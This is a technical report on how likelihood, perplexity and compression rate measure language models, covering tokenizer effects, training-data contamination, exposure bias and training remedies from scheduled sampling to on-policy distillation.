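# Exposure Bias and Training-Data Contamination in Likelihood Measurements of Language Models

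## What a likelihood measures and what it assumes

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the opening of a sentence. Combining these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence, article or book, which is called its likelihood under the model. Researchers use likelihoods to rank language models, predict how quickly people read, measure how novel a piece of writing is and detect machine-written text.

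Two separate problems can make a likelihood measurement misleading. Contamination occurs when the model has trained on the text being measured. Exposure bias occurs because the measurement has the model predict the next token of human-written text, while in use the model continues its own output.

### From single tokens to whole texts

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Tokens may be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), "blue" is likely to follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", but "refrigerator" is not.

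The tokens on which a prediction depends are its prefix. The chain rule of probability turns the predictions for single tokens into a probability for the whole text by multiplying them:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The rule is an exact identity. It conditions each prediction on the actual text, so the prediction for the fourth token uses the text's first three tokens, even if the model ranked other tokens higher at those positions. Scoring takes little compute because a single pass through the model yields the predictions for all positions at once, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*.

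### Log-likelihood, surprisal, perplexity and compression rate

A product of many numbers below 1 soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so programs add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood of the text:

$$\log P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

One token's term with its sign reversed, $-\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$, is that token's surprisal. It is zero for a token to which the model gave probability 1, and it grows as the probability shrinks. If a word spans several tokens, its surprisal is the sum of theirs. Averaging surprisal over the tokens gives the loss $L$, the quantity that training minimises, and the exponential of the loss is the perplexity:

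$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(x_t\mid x_{<t}),\qquad \mathrm{PPL}=e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model's average surprisal was the same as if each token had been one of ten equally probable options. Natural logarithms give surprisal in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Perplexity is the same either way, provided the exponential uses the same base as the logarithm.

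Bits also have a concrete meaning as file size, through a technique called arithmetic coding, which Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) apply to large models in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the token actually present, divides that part among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. The interval that remains is exactly as wide as the probability of the whole text, and a binary number inside it identifies the text. Pinning down an interval of width $P$ takes about $-\log_2 P$ bits, so probable texts get short codes, and anyone with the same model can replay the divisions to recover the original. Dividing this ideal code length by the size of the uncompressed text, which is 8 bits for each of its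 $n$ bytes, gives the compression rate:

$$\mathrm{CR}=100\cdot\frac{-\log_2 P(x_1,\dots,x_T)}{8n}$$

The ideal length omits the bit or two that a real coder adds. It also omits the size of the model, which matters much more if the aim is to save disk space. Delétang and colleagues found that the ordinary compression program gzip reduced a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 32.3% of its original size, while Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.9%. When they counted the model's parameters as part of the compressed file, Llama 2's figure rose to 1,408.9%. This report uses the compression rate to measure prediction, so the rate always excludes the model's parameters.

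To compare all the units, consider the 20-byte text "They ate maple syrup". Suppose a tokenizer splits it into its four words, attaching each space to the word after it, and a model gives the four tokens the invented probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. "Maple" is the most surprising word, at 3.32 bits, and after it "syrup" adds only 0.32 bits. If the model had trained on this sentence, the probabilities might instead be 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.95.

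| Measure | Sentence new to the model | Sentence in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.01 | 0.479 |
| Log-likelihood (nats) | −4.61 | −0.74 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| Perplexity per token | 3.16 | 1.20 |
| Ideal code length (bits) | 6.64 | 1.06 |
| Bits per byte | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Compression rate | 4.2% | 0.7% |

The right-hand column alone can't show whether the model is good at English or has trained on this sentence. Someone who saw only that column would conclude that the model predicts English extraordinarily well.

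### Tokens, words and bytes

Perplexity per token depends on how many tokens the text is split into. Suppose a second model has a smaller vocabulary, so that its tokenizer splits the same sentence into eight tokens, and it also gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.01. Its perplexity is $0.01^{-1/8}$, or 1.78. Both models gave the same text the same probability, yet the second has little more than half the perplexity of the first. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, give the extreme case of untrained models that spread their probability evenly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The loss per token is then $\log V$ on any text, so the model with the smallest vocabulary has the lowest loss even though none of them has learned anything.

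The remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. As Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2019) observe in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models*, the amount of information in a test set is the same however one segments it. The number of bytes is also the same for every tokenizer, which gives the conversion

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{T}{n}\log_2\mathrm{PPL}=\frac{T}{n}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2},\qquad \mathrm{CR}=12.5\times\text{bits per byte}$$

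with $T$ tokens and $n$ bytes. Both tokenizations of the maple syrup sentence come to 0.33 bits per byte. Some authors divide by the number of words instead and report a perplexity per word, which is usually far higher than the perplexity per token on the same text. A perplexity quoted without its unit is close to meaningless.

Measuring likelihood per byte does not make comparisons between models perfectly neutral. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (2022) notes that a sentence usually has several possible token sequences but the tokenizer produces only one, so the probability the model gives the others is not counted. Schaeffer and Koyejo found a larger effect. Tokenizers build their vocabularies from real text and turn common strings into single tokens, so even an untrained model scores better on common text, by an amount that depends on the vocabulary. On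 English web text, two published tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each gave untrained models scores that differed by 0.88 bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo also proved that a metric cannot, in general, give untrained models equal scores if it scores equal predictions equally and gives only the true distribution the best score. A per-byte score therefore describes a model together with its tokenizer. This is not a problem when the models being compared share a tokenizer, as in experiments that train the same model with and without a given text.

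### What people use likelihoods for

Researchers use likelihoods most directly to rank models by how well they predict a common body of text. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) ranks 80 models this way on newly published writing. In multiple-choice tests, the model's answer is the option with the highest log-likelihood after the question, often divided by the option's length to avoid favouring short answers. Speech recognisers and grammar checkers use likelihoods to choose between candidate sentences, preferring "back soonish" to "bassoon dish". Psycholinguists use a word's surprisal to predict how long readers will dwell on it. Researchers who study literature and science treat high surprisal as a sign of novelty. Detectors of machine writing flag passages with unusually low perplexity. Privacy and copyright researchers ask whether low perplexity is evidence that a model trained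 on a text. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), for example, presents a method for proving that a dataset was in the training data.

Likelihood predicts other abilities reasonably well when models differ in size or training, but poorly when they differ mainly in their tokenizer. Across their 80 models, Tan and colleagues found that better compression correlated strongly with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Schaeffer and Koyejo studied one network that other researchers had trained on the same documents with 85 tokenizers. Bits per byte was almost unrelated to scores on a grammar test and only weakly related to scores on mathematics and programming (correlations from +0.02 to −0.30).

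### The assumption that the text is new

Most of these uses require text that was not in the training data. Someone who scores a model on a news article usually wants to know how the model would do on news in general. This is the reason for the old rule that researchers must keep the test set out of training. Jurafsky and Martin warn that training on test sentences makes the probabilities "all look too high" and badly distorts perplexity. Attempts to detect training data are the exception, since they look for this distortion.

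The rule was easy to follow when researchers assembled their own small corpora, but it is much harder to follow with training sets that include large parts of the web. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, checked LibriSpeech, a standard speech recognition test set of books read aloud, against the Pile, a widely used training corpus. The Pile contained the source books for 6,873 of the 11,126 test utterances. To measure the effect, they trained pairs of models from scratch and added 82 more books containing test sentences to the training data of one model in each pair. In one pair, perplexity per word on the test sentences from those books was 126.34 for the clean model and 123.84 for the contaminated one.

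That is a drop of 2%, much smaller than the invented jump in the maple syrup example, and it amounts to about 0.4% of the code length. Whether 0.4% matters depends on the size of the differences one wants to detect. In the ranking by Tan and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B and Gemma-4-26B are adjacent, at 6.24% and 6.26%, a relative gap of 0.3%. An advantage of the size that Tseng and colleagues measured would be enough to reverse the order of two models this close. Texts that recur many times in the training data can shift the figure much more. Without a clean twin for comparison, an observer cannot directly know what the loss would have been if the model had never trained on the text.

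### The assumption that real prefixes tell us about generation

In training, a model learns to predict each token of a real text from the real tokens before it, a procedure known as teacher forcing. Scoring a test set also uses real prefixes. During generation, however, the model predicts each token from a prefix that includes the tokens it has already produced. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described this discrepancy between training and use. Later that year, *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) called it exposure bias, because training exposes the model to real data but never to its own predictions.

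Suppose a model has just written "They ate maple maple". Hardly any human text contains that prefix, so a low perplexity on human text is little evidence about what the model will write next. Perplexity measures the average error per step on human-written prefixes. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that it therefore misses errors that build on one another during generation.

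Exposure bias does not make the likelihood incorrect. The chain rule conditions each token on the real prefix, and the product of these probabilities is the probability that the model would produce exactly this text when sampling freely from its own predictions. However, exposure bias may make that number a poor guide to how well the model writes. Contamination raises the number itself above what the model would reach on comparable new text. The two problems also need different remedies. Testing on text published after the model was trained addresses contamination but not exposure bias. Training a model partly on its own output may help it cope with its mistakes, but the model could still have memorised the test set.

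Some uses of likelihood don't need the second assumption. A psycholinguist who predicts reading times from surprisal makes no claim about generation, because a person reading a novel also meets each word after the author's real words. Only contamination is a concern there. A developer who picks a chatbot by its perplexity depends on both assumptions.

### Other meanings of "exposure"

The word "exposure" has at least two other technical senses, both concerning training data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to mean the presence of an entity, such as a person or place, in the training corpus. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses it for a statistic that measures how strongly a model has memorised a secret that the researchers planted in its training data.

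Carlini and colleagues wanted something better than raw perplexity, because a natural phrase such as "Mary had a little lamb" can score well without ever having been in the training data. They chose a random secret from a set $R$ of equally plausible alternatives, put it into the training data, and afterwards ranked all the alternatives by the probability that the trained model gave them:

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2(\text{rank of the planted secret})$$

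In one experiment the planted sentence was "The random number is 281265017", with a billion possible nine-digit endings. The planted number ranked first in likelihood, with a negative log-likelihood of 14.63 bits. The runner-up, which differed from it in a single digit, had 18.56 bits, so the model gave the planted number about fifteen times the probability. Carlini and colleagues call these figures log-perplexities, but they are totals for the sequence, not averages per token. Since the rank is 1, the second term in the exposure formula is zero, and the exposure is $\log_2 10^9$, or 29.9.

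*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the exposure statistic to four-digit codes hidden in the data for fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training. A code that ranks first among the 10,000 alternatives has an exposure of 13.3, less than half the value for the nine-digit number, although that number also ranked first. Exposure values are therefore comparable only between sets of alternatives of the same size.

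## How exposure bias arises and why perplexity misses it

The difference between real and self-generated prefixes is easy to overlook because the same network does the same arithmetic in training and in use. Following a sentence through each procedure makes the difference clear.

### Teacher forcing and free generation

Suppose the training data contain the sentence "They ate maple syrup". Teacher forcing treats it as a series of separate prediction problems, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the surprisal of each real token. If the model gives "syrup" a low probability, the surprisal at that position is high, but the model still predicts the next token from the real sentence, so the mistake doesn't affect later positions.

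During generation, the model predicts each token from the tokens it has already produced instead of from a real sentence. A decoding algorithm uses the model's probabilities to choose each token. Sampling draws the token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps those with the highest total probability. The chosen token joins the prefix, and the procedure repeats until the model produces an end marker.

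| Step | Teacher forcing: prefix → target | Generation: prefix → chosen token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) → They | (start) → They |
| 2 | They → ate | They → ate |
| 3 | They ate → maple | They ate → maple |
| 4 | They ate maple → syrup | They ate maple → maple |
| 5 | They ate maple syrup → (end) | They ate maple maple → ? |

At step 5 the generating model has to continue a prefix that never appeared in training. Both errors and unusual but sensible words can lead to unfamiliar prefixes, and a single different token can divert a model from a solution it has memorised.

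Bengio and colleagues raised the concern while training recurrent neural networks to caption images and parse sentences. Such a network condenses the prefix into a list of numbers, called its state, and updates it after each token. A wrong token can put the network in a state that never occurred in training, which makes the next token likely to be wrong too and moves the state further from those seen in training. Ranzato and colleagues described the same cascade and also objected that training scores one token at a time, whereas researchers judge translations and summaries as wholes, often with metrics such as BLEU. BLEU counts the word sequences that a text shares with a human-written reference. Both papers proposed a mechanism and a new training method, but neither measured how much worse a model's predictions become after prefixes it generated than after prefixes from real text.

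### How errors can accumulate

Arora and colleagues quantified exposure bias by treating text generation as imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's behaviour. A program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver never sees a car halfway off the road, so after a small mistake it may have no example to follow. In text generation, the situation is the prefix and the action is the next token. The expert is an oracle, an imagined source of real text that gives the correct next-token probabilities after any prefix. Teacher forcing trains the model to copy the oracle only after prefixes that the oracle produced.

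Write $o(w\mid s)$ for the oracle's probability of token $w$ after prefix $s$, and $p(w\mid s)$ for the model's. The model's error after one prefix is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(o\,\|\,p)=\sum_{w}o(w\mid s)\,\log\frac{o(w\mid s)}{p(w\mid s)}$$

It is zero when the distributions agree, and it grows when the model gives too little probability to tokens that the oracle favours. Averaging it over real prefixes at all $T$ positions of a text gives the per-step error $\varepsilon$. Adding it up over the prefixes that the model itself produces gives the regret $R$, the total extra cost of generating with the model instead of the oracle. Arora and colleagues took from the imitation-learning literature the bounds

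$$T\varepsilon\;\le\;R\;\le\;T^{2}\varepsilon$$

If, for simplicity, each wrong token counts as an error of 1, the bounds for a text of $T=100$ tokens with a per-step error of $\varepsilon=0.01$ are 1 and 100. A model that recovers immediately from every mistake makes one mistake on average. If the first mistake instead makes every later token wrong, the average is about 37. The upper bound of 100 is higher still, since reaching it would require every token to be wrong.

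Neither bound is guaranteed to hold for the measured quantity. The lower bound assumes that a model predicts no better after its own prefixes than after real ones. The upper bound comes from a theorem about losses of at most 1 per step, and a KL divergence can exceed 1. The bounds do show the difference between errors that don't cause further errors, whose total grows in proportion to length, and errors that do, whose total can grow with the square of the length.

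Perplexity contains information about only one of the quantities in the formula. The loss on a test set, which is the logarithm of the perplexity, is approximately

$$L\approx\varepsilon+H$$

where $H$ is the average surprisal that would remain even for the oracle, because real text is partly unpredictable. $H$ is the same for every model, so a difference in loss between two models is a difference in $\varepsilon$. Both the model with one mistake per passage and the model with 37 have $\varepsilon=0.01$, and their perplexities would be identical. Perplexity also takes no account of the decoding algorithm, although the same model can write passable text with one algorithm and nonsense with another.

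### The GPT-2 experiment

To measure regret, Arora and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. They split the training set of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into chunks of 512 tokens. They then gave GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of a chunk as a prompt and had it continue the text, using 20,000 prompts in all. The true oracle is unavailable, so they used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-103 instead. They mainly report the excess error, which is the percentage by which regret exceeds its lower bound $T\varepsilon$.

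| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 60.96% | 0.899 |
| Beam search (5 candidates) | 69.72% | 0.809 |
| Plain sampling | 39.37% | 0.188 |
| Sampling with flattened probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 24.75% | 0.156 |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35.37% | 0.169 |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that total 94% | 48.71% | 0.222 |
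| Human text | – | 0.027 |

Greedy decoding has an excess error of 60.96% in the paper's table of results, but the figure is over 70% in the caption of the excess-error graph. Even beam search, the worst method in the table, is just under 70%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the safest reading is that greedy decoding's excess error was between 60% and a little over 70%.

GPT-2 produced visibly poor text with greedy decoding. After a prompt about a Civil War blockade, it wrote "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans" and then repeated the sentence over and over. Yet the model's perplexity on held-out WikiText-103 was 37.50, which Arora and colleagues regard as low for a model that had not been trained on that dataset.

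Accumulated error grew faster than text length, and Arora and colleagues call the growth near-quadratic. But it remained far below the worst case. For a text of about 500 tokens, the upper bound on regret is about 500 times the lower bound, which describes errors that do not accumulate. An excess of 61% puts the regret at 1.6 times the lower bound.

Arora and colleagues also report that log-perplexity correlates almost perfectly with per-step error (0.9997) and only weakly with regret per token (0.4003). The first correlation follows almost by definition from the formula for $L$. The second supports the argument less than it seems to, because it was computed across different text lengths for a single model and so does not show that perplexity would rank several models in the wrong order.

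The stand-in oracle is the weakest part of the design. The prompts came from the training split of the dataset used to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning normally uses that split, so the oracle had very probably trained on the passages behind the prompts. This contamination would make the oracle's predictions unusually confident after real prefixes, widen its distance from GPT-2 there and so raise $\varepsilon$, which would make the excess look smaller than it is. The oracle's predictions after machine-written prefixes may add another error, in the opposite direction or of unknown sign, because they come from another GPT-2 and not a human writer. The two models may make similar predictions after prefixes that a person would find strange. That might help explain why temperature 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common, had the lowest excess error.

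### The case that models recover

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested the claim more directly by replacing self-generated prefixes with real text. If self-generated prefixes make a model's output worse, the model should write much better after a real prefix of the same length, and the advantage should increase with prefix length.

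In an informal trial, a model trained on WikiText-103 continued four kinds of prefix: real text, the model's own text, real text with its words shuffled, and random words. Its continuations of real and self-generated prefixes did not differ noticeably in quality. The model wrote fairly good text even after shuffled words, and it kept some basic grammar after random ones.

They compare the two kinds of prefix using two ratios. The first scores continuations with BLEU and similar measures of quality and diversity, then divides the score after real prefixes by the score after the model's own. The second measures the distance between the model's probabilities for the next word and the true ones, then divides the average distance after self-generated prefixes by the average after real prefixes. For both ratios, a value of 1 means that the kind of prefix makes no difference, and a value above 1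 indicates exposure bias.

The next-word metric requires the true next-word probabilities, and He et al. obtained them with a design that improves on the GPT-2 experiment. They sampled a whole training set from one trained model and trained a smaller model on the samples. Because the first model was the source of the training text, it provided the true probabilities after any prefix.

| Measure | Own prefixes against real | Shuffled prefixes against real |
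|---|---|---|
| BLEU of continuations | 0.998–1.003 | 1.059–1.102 |
| Distance of next-word probabilities (Jensen–Shannon) | 1.011–1.027 | 1.869–1.886 |
| Human ratings of quality | 1.005–1.012 | – |
| Human ratings of consistency with the context | 1.031–1.038 | – |

The ranges cover prefixes of 20 to 60 words, and none of the measures rose steadily with prefix length. The shuffled prefixes test whether the metrics can detect damage. BLEU barely can, since fully shuffling the prefix changed it by only 6 to 10%. The next-word distance rose by almost 90%, so its value of 1.01 to 1.03 for self-generated prefixes is much better evidence of a small effect than BLEU is. The raters' larger gap in consistency can also be explained without exposure bias, because they compared each continuation with its prefix, and the model's prefixes were themselves worse.

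He and colleagues also tested whether the effect of a damaged prefix lasts. They shuffled the prefix, let the model generate a stretch of text, and scored only what came after it. The longer the stretch, the smaller the remaining damage. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it counteracts the accumulation of errors. The version they published two years later, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021), keeps this conclusion.

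They also use a two-letter language to argue that strong exposure bias should be rare. Suppose real texts begin with A or B equally often, and a model predicts the second letter badly after A but perfectly after B. If the model starts 90% of its own texts with A, its average error is 0.36 on its own prefixes and 0.2 on real ones, a ratio of 1.8. But training is unlikely to produce such a model. Good predictions after B suggest that B was common in the training data, and a model that had learned this would also start its own texts with B more often. In general, a model tends to generate the kinds of prefix it was trained on most.

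Researchers also disagree about what counts as measuring exposure bias. Xu et al. (2019) compared a model's performance on training data with its performance on unseen test data. He et al. object that this measures the generalisation gap, the ordinary loss of accuracy on new material. The objection is sound because both halves of the comparison use human-written prefixes, so it doesn't test the mismatch between human-written and model-generated prefixes. A difference between seen and unseen text is much closer to what contamination produces.

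### Is teacher forcing at fault?

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues that teacher forcing is not a procedural mistake, because the chain rule means that maximising the likelihood of real texts requires training on real prefixes. He et al. add that training fits the same distribution the model samples from. In the notation above, the KL divergence between whole real texts and whole model texts is exactly $T\varepsilon$, so a model with $\varepsilon=0$ would generate perfectly.

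Real models fall short of that, and likelihood does not distinguish between some of the ways they do. Schmidt points out that probability assigned to sentences outside the test set lowers the score by the same amount whether those sentences are fluent or malformed. He therefore defines exposure bias as a failure to generalise under some criterion other than likelihood, which researchers usually leave unstated. On this view, many proposed cures are forms of regularisation (techniques that prevent overfitting), and researchers who propose them should say what they want the model to be good at.

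This does not refute the argument about perplexity. Likelihood weights an error after a given prefix by how often that prefix occurs in real text, but how often a reader of generated text sees the error depends on how often the model produces that prefix. Schmidt disputes the proposed cause of generation errors and the proposed remedy more than the existence of the errors.

The papers' estimates of the size of exposure bias conflict less than their titles suggest. For plain sampling, the 39% excess in the GPT-2 experiment corresponds to a ratio of 1.39, while He and colleagues measured 1.01 to 1.03. GPT-2 wrote up to 512 tokens, and its oracle was an approximation. He and colleagues had an exact oracle but mostly used prefixes of 60 words or fewer, with some trials at 80 and 100. They showed that exposure bias was slight in short, freely sampled passages in the style of the training data.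 Arora and colleagues showed that perplexity cannot rule out error accumulation, and they found some evidence of it in longer texts. The repetition under greedy decoding is harder to interpret, because always choosing the most likely token would make text unnatural even if the model's probabilities were perfect.

Recent models write far longer texts, and there the gap between likelihood scores and generation can be wide. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compressed three Qwen3 models by quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. They compressed the models to two levels, both below three bits per parameter, then used teacher forcing to train each one to match an uncompressed model's predictions on fixed texts. The retrained models kept 86% of the uncompressed models' score on nine question-answering tests, which only compare the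 likelihoods of given answers. They kept 27% on MATH-500, whose problems took the uncompressed models about 410 tokens to answer, and 16% on AMC23, a set of competition problems that took about 3,200 tokens.

The 86% overstates how much performance the compressed models kept, because guessing earns points on a multiple-choice test. Before retraining, these models solved nothing on the generation tests but still scored about 35% on question answering. Subtracting that floor from the scores lowers the share kept to about 60%, close to the 56% and 59% on two tests of arithmetic and programming whose answers need about 130 tokens. Performance still collapses on longer answers. Longer problems are also harder, but the outputs suggest drift. At the milder compression level, 70% of the smallest model's MATH-500 answers ended in repeated phrases, compared with 12% for the uncompressed version.

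### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues' remedy, scheduled sampling, mixes the model's own tokens into the training prefixes. At each position, the prefix receives the real previous token with probability $q$ and a token chosen by the model otherwise. $q$ starts near 1, while the model's choices are still almost random, and decreases as the model improves. The target is always the real next token.

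The method raised image captioning scores on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, from 89.5 to 92.1, and it contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. Using the model's own tokens throughout training lowered the score to 49.7. In a control experiment, Bengio and colleagues inserted random tokens instead of the model's, and the score still rose from 89.5 to 90.9. Noise unrelated to the model's own mistakes therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement, as one would expect if the method works partly as regularisation.

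Ranzato and colleagues illustrate the problem with fixed targets using the sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk" so far, the next target is still the fifth word of the original, "walk", so training teaches the model to write "walk" again.

Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, showed that the difficulty goes deeper than awkward examples. For texts of two tokens, with $P$ for the real distribution and $Q$ for the model, scheduled sampling minimises

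$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{x_1}\|Q_{x_1})+q\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{x_2\mid z}\|Q_{x_2\mid z})+(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{x_2}\|Q_{x_2\mid z})$$

The middle term is ordinary teacher forcing. In the last term, the model has replaced the first token with $z$, but the second token still comes from the original text and is unrelated to $z$. The best prediction is then the overall frequency of second tokens, whatever the prefix contains.

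In a language with only two phrases, "maple syrup" and "olive oil", in equal numbers, a model trained with teacher forcing learns that "syrup" always follows "maple". With $q=0.5$, half of the training prefixes are the model's own, and half of the model's "maple" prefixes are paired with "oil", the next word in the original text. The optimal model then writes "oil" after "maple" a quarter of the time. As $q$ approaches zero, its prediction no longer depends on the first word. More data cannot fix this because the objective has the wrong optimum, which makes the method statistically inconsistent.

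A model trained to that optimum would also have a higher perplexity on real text than a teacher-forced one. In practice, Schmidt notes, work on scheduled sampling and related methods has reported better likelihoods on test data. Huszár suspected that training had stopped before the model reached the objective's optimum. That would reconcile the results with the theory, but it would also mean that the method's success depends partly on when training stops.

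Huszár himself attributes the problem to the direction of the KL divergence. Maximum likelihood minimises $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$, which heavily penalises a model for missing anything that occurs in real text. An imperfect model therefore spreads its probability widely and sometimes produces text nobody would write. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, penalises a model for producing such text, at the risk of losing variety. Huszár considered it the better goal for generation but impractical, because computing it requires the true probability of whatever the model writes.

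### Training on whole outputs

Ranzato and colleagues' method, MIXER, replaces token-by-token targets with a reward for the whole sentence. The model writes a sentence and receives a reward, such as its BLEU score against a reference. Training then makes the chosen tokens more probable if the reward was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. This is reinforcement learning, and it fails with an untrained model, because a model choosing at random among thousands of words almost never writes a sentence that earns a useful reward. MIXER therefore starts with a teacher-forced model. It first applies the reward only to the last two or three tokens of each sentence, then extends that stretch backwards until it covers the whole sentence.

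| Task (metric) | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER changes both the prefixes and the objective, so these gains do not isolate the effect of exposure bias. The objective also affects the scores. A summariser that MIXER trained on ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences from the reference summary, reached a BLEU score of only 5.80. The teacher-forced model scored 8.16, although its training had left it with more exposure bias.

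In *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning*, Sabour, Chan and Norouzi (2018) trained a model only on its own prefixes while still giving it a target for every token. They aimed to minimize edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. For each prefix the model produces, an algorithm finds every next character that still allows the smallest possible final distance. If the correct text begins "as he" and the model has written "as e", the best next characters are "e", "h" or a space, each of which still allows a final distance of one edit. Because the target adapts to the model's mistakes, the method avoids Ranzato and colleagues' problem with the repeated "walk". In speech recognition, it lowered the word error rate on a standard Wall Street Journal test to 9.3%, the best result at the time for systems of its kind.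 But it requires a single correct output, which an essay or a conversation does not have.

### On-policy distillation

Research on large models in 2025 and 2026 replaces the transcript with a second model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a stronger "teacher". The older, off-policy form trains the student on texts that the teacher wrote, so the student has the usual exposure bias. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token after every prefix that the student has produced. With $\pi_S$ for the student and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the two objectives are

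$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{teacher's text}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\|\pi_S),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{on}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{student's text}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\|\pi_T)$$

The on-policy objective uses the direction of the KL divergence that Huszár favoured. It has become practical because the teacher's probabilities can be used in place of the unknown probabilities of real text. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own text but gives it only one reward for a whole answer. A teacher provides information about every token, an advantage that Thinking Machines Lab emphasised in 2025.

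Chen and colleagues trained their compressed models with on-policy distillation and a reward for correct answers. In the smallest model, the share of MATH-500 answers that ended in loops fell from 70% to 17%, and accuracy rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, close to the uncompressed model's 27.2%. Teacher-forced training of similar length improved reasoning much less. The comparison supports the idea that the prefixes matter, but it does not isolate their effect, because the reward also played a part and the smallest model's teacher was larger than the uncompressed original.

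### When the teacher becomes unreliable

The teacher may also not have been trained on text like a student's muddled reasoning. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dual exposure bias" in distillation. Off-policy training leaves the student unprepared to continue its own prefixes. On-policy training uses the teacher's predictions after prefixes the teacher would never have written, a problem the paper calls reversed exposure bias. As texts grew longer, the teacher's predictions after student-written prefixes moved further from its predictions after its own prefixes. The teacher also consistently gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did.

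A good teacher should assign low probability to bad steps, so low probabilities alone do not show that a teacher is unreliable. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests reliability more directly by having a teacher finish mathematical solutions that a weak student had begun and measuring how often it reached the right answer. The teacher's accuracy fell quickly towards the student's own level as the student's part grew longer. Its guidance also became less useful. A student guided only on the first 30% of its tokens learned about as much as one guided throughout, while a student guided only on the last 30% learned almost nothing.

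Giving early tokens more weight therefore speeds up training. After ten training steps, one student model with 4 billion parameters scored 49.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with the extra weight and 42.4% without it. By the end of training, the gap had narrowed to 49.7% against 48.0%.

Wang and colleagues instead let the student write until the teacher's probability for a step drops below a threshold, then go back to the last acceptable step and have the teacher continue from there. The training text keeps the student's faulty passage, followed by a word such as "However" and the teacher's correction, so that the student also learns to recover from its errors. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the student averaged 66.64% across mathematics tests, compared with 59.37% for the best competing method in that experiment. In tests on smaller models, the method had almost no advantage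 over a recent version of plain on-policy distillation, scoring 33.75% against 32.91% on AIME 2024 and 79.0% against 79.2% on MATH problems. Reversed exposure bias appears to be real, but it did little harm to the final result in that comparison.

Liao and colleagues explain when it should matter. They study agents, models that act over many steps by running code or searching the web, and they compare the training objective with an ideal one that has perfect guidance on every history the student will meet. At each step, the gap between the two objectives is at most

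$$2B\cdot\mathrm{TV}(d_S,\rho)+\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\big[\text{teacher's error after }h\big]$$

Here $d_S$ is the distribution of histories that the student produces, $\rho$ is the distribution used in training, and $B$ is the largest possible loss. TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Training entirely on the student's histories makes the first term zero but can make the second large. Training entirely on the teacher's histories does the reverse.

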